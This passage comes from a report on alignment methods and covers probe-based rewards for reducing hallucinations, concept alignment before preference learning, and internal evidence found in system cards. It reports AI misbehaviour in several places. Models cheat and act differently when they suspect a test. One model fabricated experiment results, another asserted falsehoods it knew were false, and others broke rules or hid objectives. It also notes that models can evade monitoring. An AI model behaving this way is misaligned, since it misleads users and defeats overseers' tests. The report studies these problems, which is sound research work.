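The hiding step was essential for control, because without it the model mostly bypassed the labelled neurons. Sun and colleagues say the model matches ordinary ones in quality, on the grounds that text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of around 500. But its perplexity was higher on three of the four datasets and almost double on one, so the design does seem to reduce quality somewhat.

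It also covers very few concepts. The text-generating models used the datasets' own labels as concepts, such as four kinds of news. A chatbot version had four neurons: two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and two make the answer harmless or toxic. It classified requests with 99.96% accuracy, and setting the answer neurons worked 91% of the time. The same control would let anyone with access to the neurons make the chatbot toxic.

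These are the most literal kind of specified representations, because developers choose the concepts before training begins. The approach therefore suits cases where the important concepts are few and known, but is much less suitable for a medical assistant, which needs open-ended knowledge.

### Using internal features as a reward

Section 6 noted that developers could compute a reward from a model's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this to reduce hallucinations, which here are factual claims that a search of the web doesn't support. Checking every claim with a large model and a search engine is expensive. The researchers paid for such checks on a limited set of texts and trained probes to predict the results from the activations of Gemma-3-12B. The training then worked as follows:

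1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe finds the claims in it, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable remark.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Each estimates the probability that the remark deals properly with the error.
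4. The reward multiplies this probability by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original model assigns. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring remarks more likely.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that the same number of checks by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost $344,000, or 90 times as much.

With the complete system, which generates 32 candidate remarks and picks from the best, hallucinations fell by 58%. That total has three parts:

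| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Earlier corrections in the text make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| The remarks fix or retract false claims | 13 |

Training changed the model's unaided answers much less than the headline figure suggests, because most of the benefit requires the probes to keep running and the corrections to appear in the text. With the same monitoring but no reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The probes also caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 42% of the ones they caught were still not properly resolved.

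The probes did provide information that the model couldn't give in words. The researchers generated 256 remarks for each error and picked one. Picking with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than picking by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. This is further evidence that activations can contain information a model doesn't use in its answers (section 2).

The model lost little capability. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. It made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the system may have partly learned Gemini's mistakes. The researchers audited samples by hand to check for this.

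The probes are meant to detect a specified representation, of whether a claim is true and whether a remark corrects it, but the training doesn't require the model to have that representation. During training, the reward probes are applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so the model being trained can raise its reward only by writing different text. This prevents it from altering its own activations to satisfy the probes, a danger that section 9 discusses. It also makes the method more like the AI judges of section 6 than its name suggests, except that the reward comes from activations instead of a written opinion. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's, so developers could run one model instead of two.

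## Can goals for representations replace training on preferences?

Goals for representations can't yet replace training on preferences. Nobody can list every concept a good assistant needs, and a model can represent a concept accurately without acting on it. Such goals can still help developers interpret people's choices, and looking inside a model can expose faults that behavioural tests miss.

### Behaviour is what affects people

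Some people see a model's internals only as a means to good behaviour, because a model that recommends the wrong dose can harm a patient whatever activations produced the recommendation. On this view, if two models would act identically in every situation, there is no reason to prefer the one with more human-like representations. Many different representations can produce the same outputs (section 3). A goal for representations may also be the wrong goal, since fitting a vision model only to people's similarity judgements made it less accurate (section 8).

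This position doesn't tie anyone to preferences. A hospital could judge its assistant by whether patients recovered instead of whether they liked the advice.

The words "in every situation" are the difficulty, because developers can test only some situations and a model may treat a test differently from real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

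Tests can also make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment with one environment. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit OpenAI's finding that the apparent purpose of a test matters more than simply being in one.

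A defender of the behavioural view can reply that both studies found these gaps by comparing behaviours, without examining activations. OpenAI has started to track the gap directly. This reply works well for mistakes that are common and reversible, but for a rare and disastrous action, evidence from real use comes too late. Even an unreliable warning from the model's internals would then be worth having.

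### Concepts before preferences

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system has to understand people's concepts before it can learn their preferences correctly, because what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. An observer with the wrong concepts will misread people's choices, and more data may only make it more confident in the misreading.

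Suppose someone walks home by an eight-minute path instead of a five-minute path that runs along a bicycle lane. An observer with no concept of a bicycle lane sees only a long path and a short one. It initially considers it equally likely that the walker likes short paths or long ones, and assumes that people take the path that suits them 90% of the time. After one walk, it assigns a 90% probability to the walker liking long paths, and after three such walks, 99.9%.

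An observer with the concept of a bicycle lane can also consider the possibility that the walker likes short paths but avoids bicycle lanes. The last column of the table adds a second walk, in which neither path has a bicycle lane and the walker takes the shorter one.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After the first walk | After the second walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long paths | 33% | 47% | 9% |
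| Likes short paths, avoids bicycle lanes | 33% | 47% | 82% |
| Likes short paths, ignores bicycle lanes | 33% | 5% | 9% |

After the same two walks, the observer without the concept is back at 50% for each of its hypotheses, as if the walker had no consistent preference. But even the observer with the concept needs to see more behaviour after the first walk, because it can't yet tell a liking for long paths from a dislike of bicycle lanes.

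*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to formalise this. It models the meaning of a value as a function that scores each option by how far it promotes that value. For a traveller, efficiency could be scored as negative journey time. The first observer in the walker's case has a function for efficiency but none for safety from bicycles, so it mistakes the walker's concern about safety for a dislike of efficiency.

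### Inferring what someone has noticed

Rane and colleagues work with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's goals from their actions. If $\zeta$ is the path a person took and $R$ is the reward function that describes what they want, the standard method computes

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\, P(R)$$

This assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture, $T$, of what each action leads to. But people simplify, and may overlook things. The researchers therefore add the person's own picture, $\tilde{T}$, which they call a construal, and infer both together:

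$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Their examples reverse the walker's case, because here the person lacks a concept. If someone stands in a bicycle lane without noticing it, an observer who assumes they have noticed may think they want a bicycle to hit them.

How much could ignoring the construal matter? Rane and colleagues use a known result to limit the difference in performance between what an observer learns with and without it:

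$$\text{gap} \leq \frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor is the largest mismatch between the two pictures for any action $a$ in any state $s$. If the largest reward is 1 and the mismatch is 0.2, the gap is at most 0.4 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, but can be up to 18 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the second case, the total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so the formula rules out very little. The error can therefore be severe, although the formula doesn't show that it will be.

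The researchers therefore ran a simulation, which they illustrate with Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can only reach the bakery by walking through an unlocked building, and if she doesn't realise she can do this, she goes to the restaurant. In the simulation, a walker who overlooked such shortcuts could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for the other goal, which the walker had visited twice, while the joint method inferred the correct preference. When the walker understood the shortcuts, the two methods did equally well.

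One hundred people then watched the same paths and judged what each walker preferred and whether the walker had noticed the shortcuts. They identified the preference correctly 98% or 99% of the time in three scenarios, and 70% of the time in the difficult one. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but these correlations rest on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that a walker might overlook the shortcuts and think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about what someone else has noticed, but it doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted.

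### A prerequisite is not a replacement

The joint method still infers Alice's preferences from her actions. Concepts help an observer interpret her choices, but they don't specify what she prefers. The argument therefore supports using better representations in preference learning, but gives no reason to abandon preference learning.

The observer needs an accurate map of the city and a separate record of what Alice has noticed. It does not need to represent the city as Alice does, and if it replaced its map with hers, it could not tell her about the unlocked building. This arrangement is closer to what this report calls a specified representation than to a human-similar one.

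An observer can sometimes predict choices without the right concept. If every bicycle lane in the town had trees beside it, an observer that knew about trees but not bicycle lanes could still predict the walker's route. It would be wrong only on a street that had one without the other. Shared concepts therefore matter most for predicting choices in new situations.

Even a perfect set of concepts wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may represent a value accurately and not act on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a likely example. In a chat with no tools for running code, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs". Anthropic examined the activations at those words with a natural language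 autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a description in ordinary language. According to the descriptions, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment.

The same card reports a case visible in the model's written reasoning. On a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 recognised that some claims were false, including that the moon landing was faked. It asserted them anyway, because the system prompt called for it and the model judged the harm to be low. Preventing this required training the model to act on the concept of truth it already had, rather than improving that concept.

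### Combining the two

Reis and La Cava argue that developers should combine behavioural and representational methods because the two kinds of method fail in different ways. They call their proposal integrated alignment and base it on immune systems and computer security, which both rely on overlapping defences. Developers would examine a model at every scale, from single neurons to whole behaviours, and use the results of each method to help interpret the others. They would also keep testing after release, tone down detectors that raise too many false alarms, and plan for the failure of any single method.

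The most useful of their principles is "strategic diversity", which means checking a model with different methods from those used to align it. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and training fixes every fault it targets without creating new ones. A behavioural test detects 80 of the faults. An internal test detects 70% of those 80 and 70% of the other 20.

| Step | Faults found | Faults left after fixing them |
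|---|---|---|
| Train on the behavioural test | 80 | 20 |
| Repeat the behavioural test | 0 | 20 |
| Use the internal test | 14 | 6 |

The repeated test gives a perfect result because training has removed exactly the faults that test can detect. The internal test finds most of the remaining faults, though it would find fewer if both tests tended to miss the same ones.

Combining tests can produce more false alarms. If each of two tests wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, independently of the other, together they flag almost 10%. Reis and La Cava acknowledge this problem, along with the extra computation and the difficulty of interpreting conflicting results. Their paper sets out broad principles and contains no experiment, and the comparison with immune systems can't show whether today's internal methods are good enough to serve as an independent check.

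Reis and La Cava describe a blind audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which four teams examined a model trained to have hidden objectives. One team uncovered the objectives by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, which requires access to the model's internals, and by using a behavioural attack, in which the auditors write the beginning of the assistant's answer and let the model continue. Because the team used both methods, its success doesn't show how much the access added. To measure that, researchers would have to compare equally skilled teams with and without access.

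Reis and La Cava also cite work by Ji and colleagues that substantially reduced deceptive behaviour by monitoring both a model's behaviour and its internal representations during reinforcement learning. This supports combining the two in training. It is weaker evidence for using internal representations as an independent check, because the internal measure was part of the training.

### Internal evidence in system cards

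Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how a developer uses internal evidence beside behavioural tests. For Mythos 5.1, an investigator based on Claude read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. It used the natural language autoencoder to look for places where the activations differed from the text, and people then reviewed the patterns it found. In some transcripts, the model:

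- left out a caveat that its activations represented as important
- represented the user as having approved an action when the user hadn't
- reasoned at length about a harmful action that it had apparently already settled on
- broke a rule, represented this as wrong, and described it as routine.

Anthropic found similar patterns in earlier models and doesn't regard any of them as a sign of significant misalignment.

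Over many simulated months in another transcript, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it, declined to make major decisions for them and encouraged them to see friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the autoencoder repeatedly described the activations as those for a scored exercise. A behavioural test would have recorded a success, but the internal evidence raises the question of whether the model would treat a real user the same way.

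These readings have weaknesses. The autoencoder is also a model and can be wrong, the investigator belonged to the same family as the model under investigation, and a sample of flagged transcripts can't show how common a pattern is. But the readings can distinguish cases that look the same in a transcript. In the browser game, the transcript alone proves that the model's report was false, because the model couldn't run code. Only the activations suggest that the model fabricated the report rather than making a mistake, and fabrication calls for a different remedy.

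Evidence from models' internals may also become more necessary. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Developers can go further and change the internal state. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This might mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test when real users attempted misuse. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

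Later models represent the difference more clearly. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the more recent card for Mythos 5.2, in which a judge found internal evidence in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because suspicion could make the model's choices more careful or less careful. Internal evidence can show that a test may be unrepresentative, but developers still have to measure how behaviour changes.

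### Limits, and what can be done about them

Developers can specify only the concepts that someone has thought to name. Training on preferences has an advantage here, because a patient can tell that one explanation is kinder than another without being able to define kindness. Rane and colleagues face a similar limit, because they built the one possible misunderstanding into their model by hand. They accept that this would not be enough in real settings, which have countless features.

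Some methods, including sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and similarity judgements, don't start from a list of concepts. They help people discover concepts, but someone still has to recognise that a concept is important before making it a goal. An English description may also distort a concept that English has no word for.

Outsiders can't use internal methods on a model whose weights are private (section 1). Reis and La Cava recommend releasing weights, or giving approved researchers access in a secure environment. Without either, outsiders depend on what developers choose to measure and publish, as cheema's complaint illustrates.

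An internal measure can also become unreliable once developers train a model to satisfy it, because the model may learn to do so without acquiring the property the measure was meant to indicate. Strategic diversity suggests keeping some internal measures out of training and using them only for checking, which would partly address this problem.

### Whose concepts?

Making a model's concepts match people's means choosing which people, because concepts vary between them. Some of this variation shows up in language. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, 2020) compared words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using vectors learned from each language's Wikipedia. For each word, they found its nearest neighbours, translated these into a second language, and measured how well the word's similarities to its neighbours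 correlated between the two languages. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations.

The English word "beautiful", for example, is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of those words are much further from "beau" (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20). The table shows the average score across languages for some of the meanings. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

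| Meaning | Score |
|---|---|
| Numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

The words that matched best across languages belonged to highly structured sets, such as numbers. Words for physical things that exist everywhere did not match especially well. Languages matched better when they had a more recent common ancestor, or when their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation in how well languages matched.

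Two collections of English text scored only 0.53 on average when compared with each other, so much of the mismatch comes from the texts and the method, and a score of 0.37 for "dog" is better than it looks. The scores also correlated only modestly with people's ratings of how similar translations are (0.33 for Dutch and English, 0.29 for Japanese and English). Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and how concrete a meaning is. But *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023), which used Wikipedia in 35 languages and essays by 38,500 learners of English, found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. Both studies found that meanings vary with culture and geography.

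For a medical assistant, this suggests that instructions about doses and times may translate more reliably than questions about whether a patient feels sad. A model that learned its concepts from one group could misinterpret other groups and still score well on a test built from the first group's judgements.

Choosing whose concepts to use resembles choosing whose preferences to use. In both cases, an average can hide a minority, and the people who supply the data have more influence than those who don't. But people with conflicting preferences may want incompatible actions, whereas one model can often hold different concepts. It could, for example, interpret "sad" according to the speaker's language. The assistant also needs the patient's concepts to understand a question and the clinician's to answer it.

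But differences in concepts are harder to notice than differences in preferences. People can object to an answer they dislike, but few will see how a model organizes concepts. When members of the public voted on how a chatbot should behave (section 6), one of the resulting principles was that it should choose the most respectful response. People can all vote for that principle and still disagree about which responses are respectful, and the vote count won't show this disagreement.
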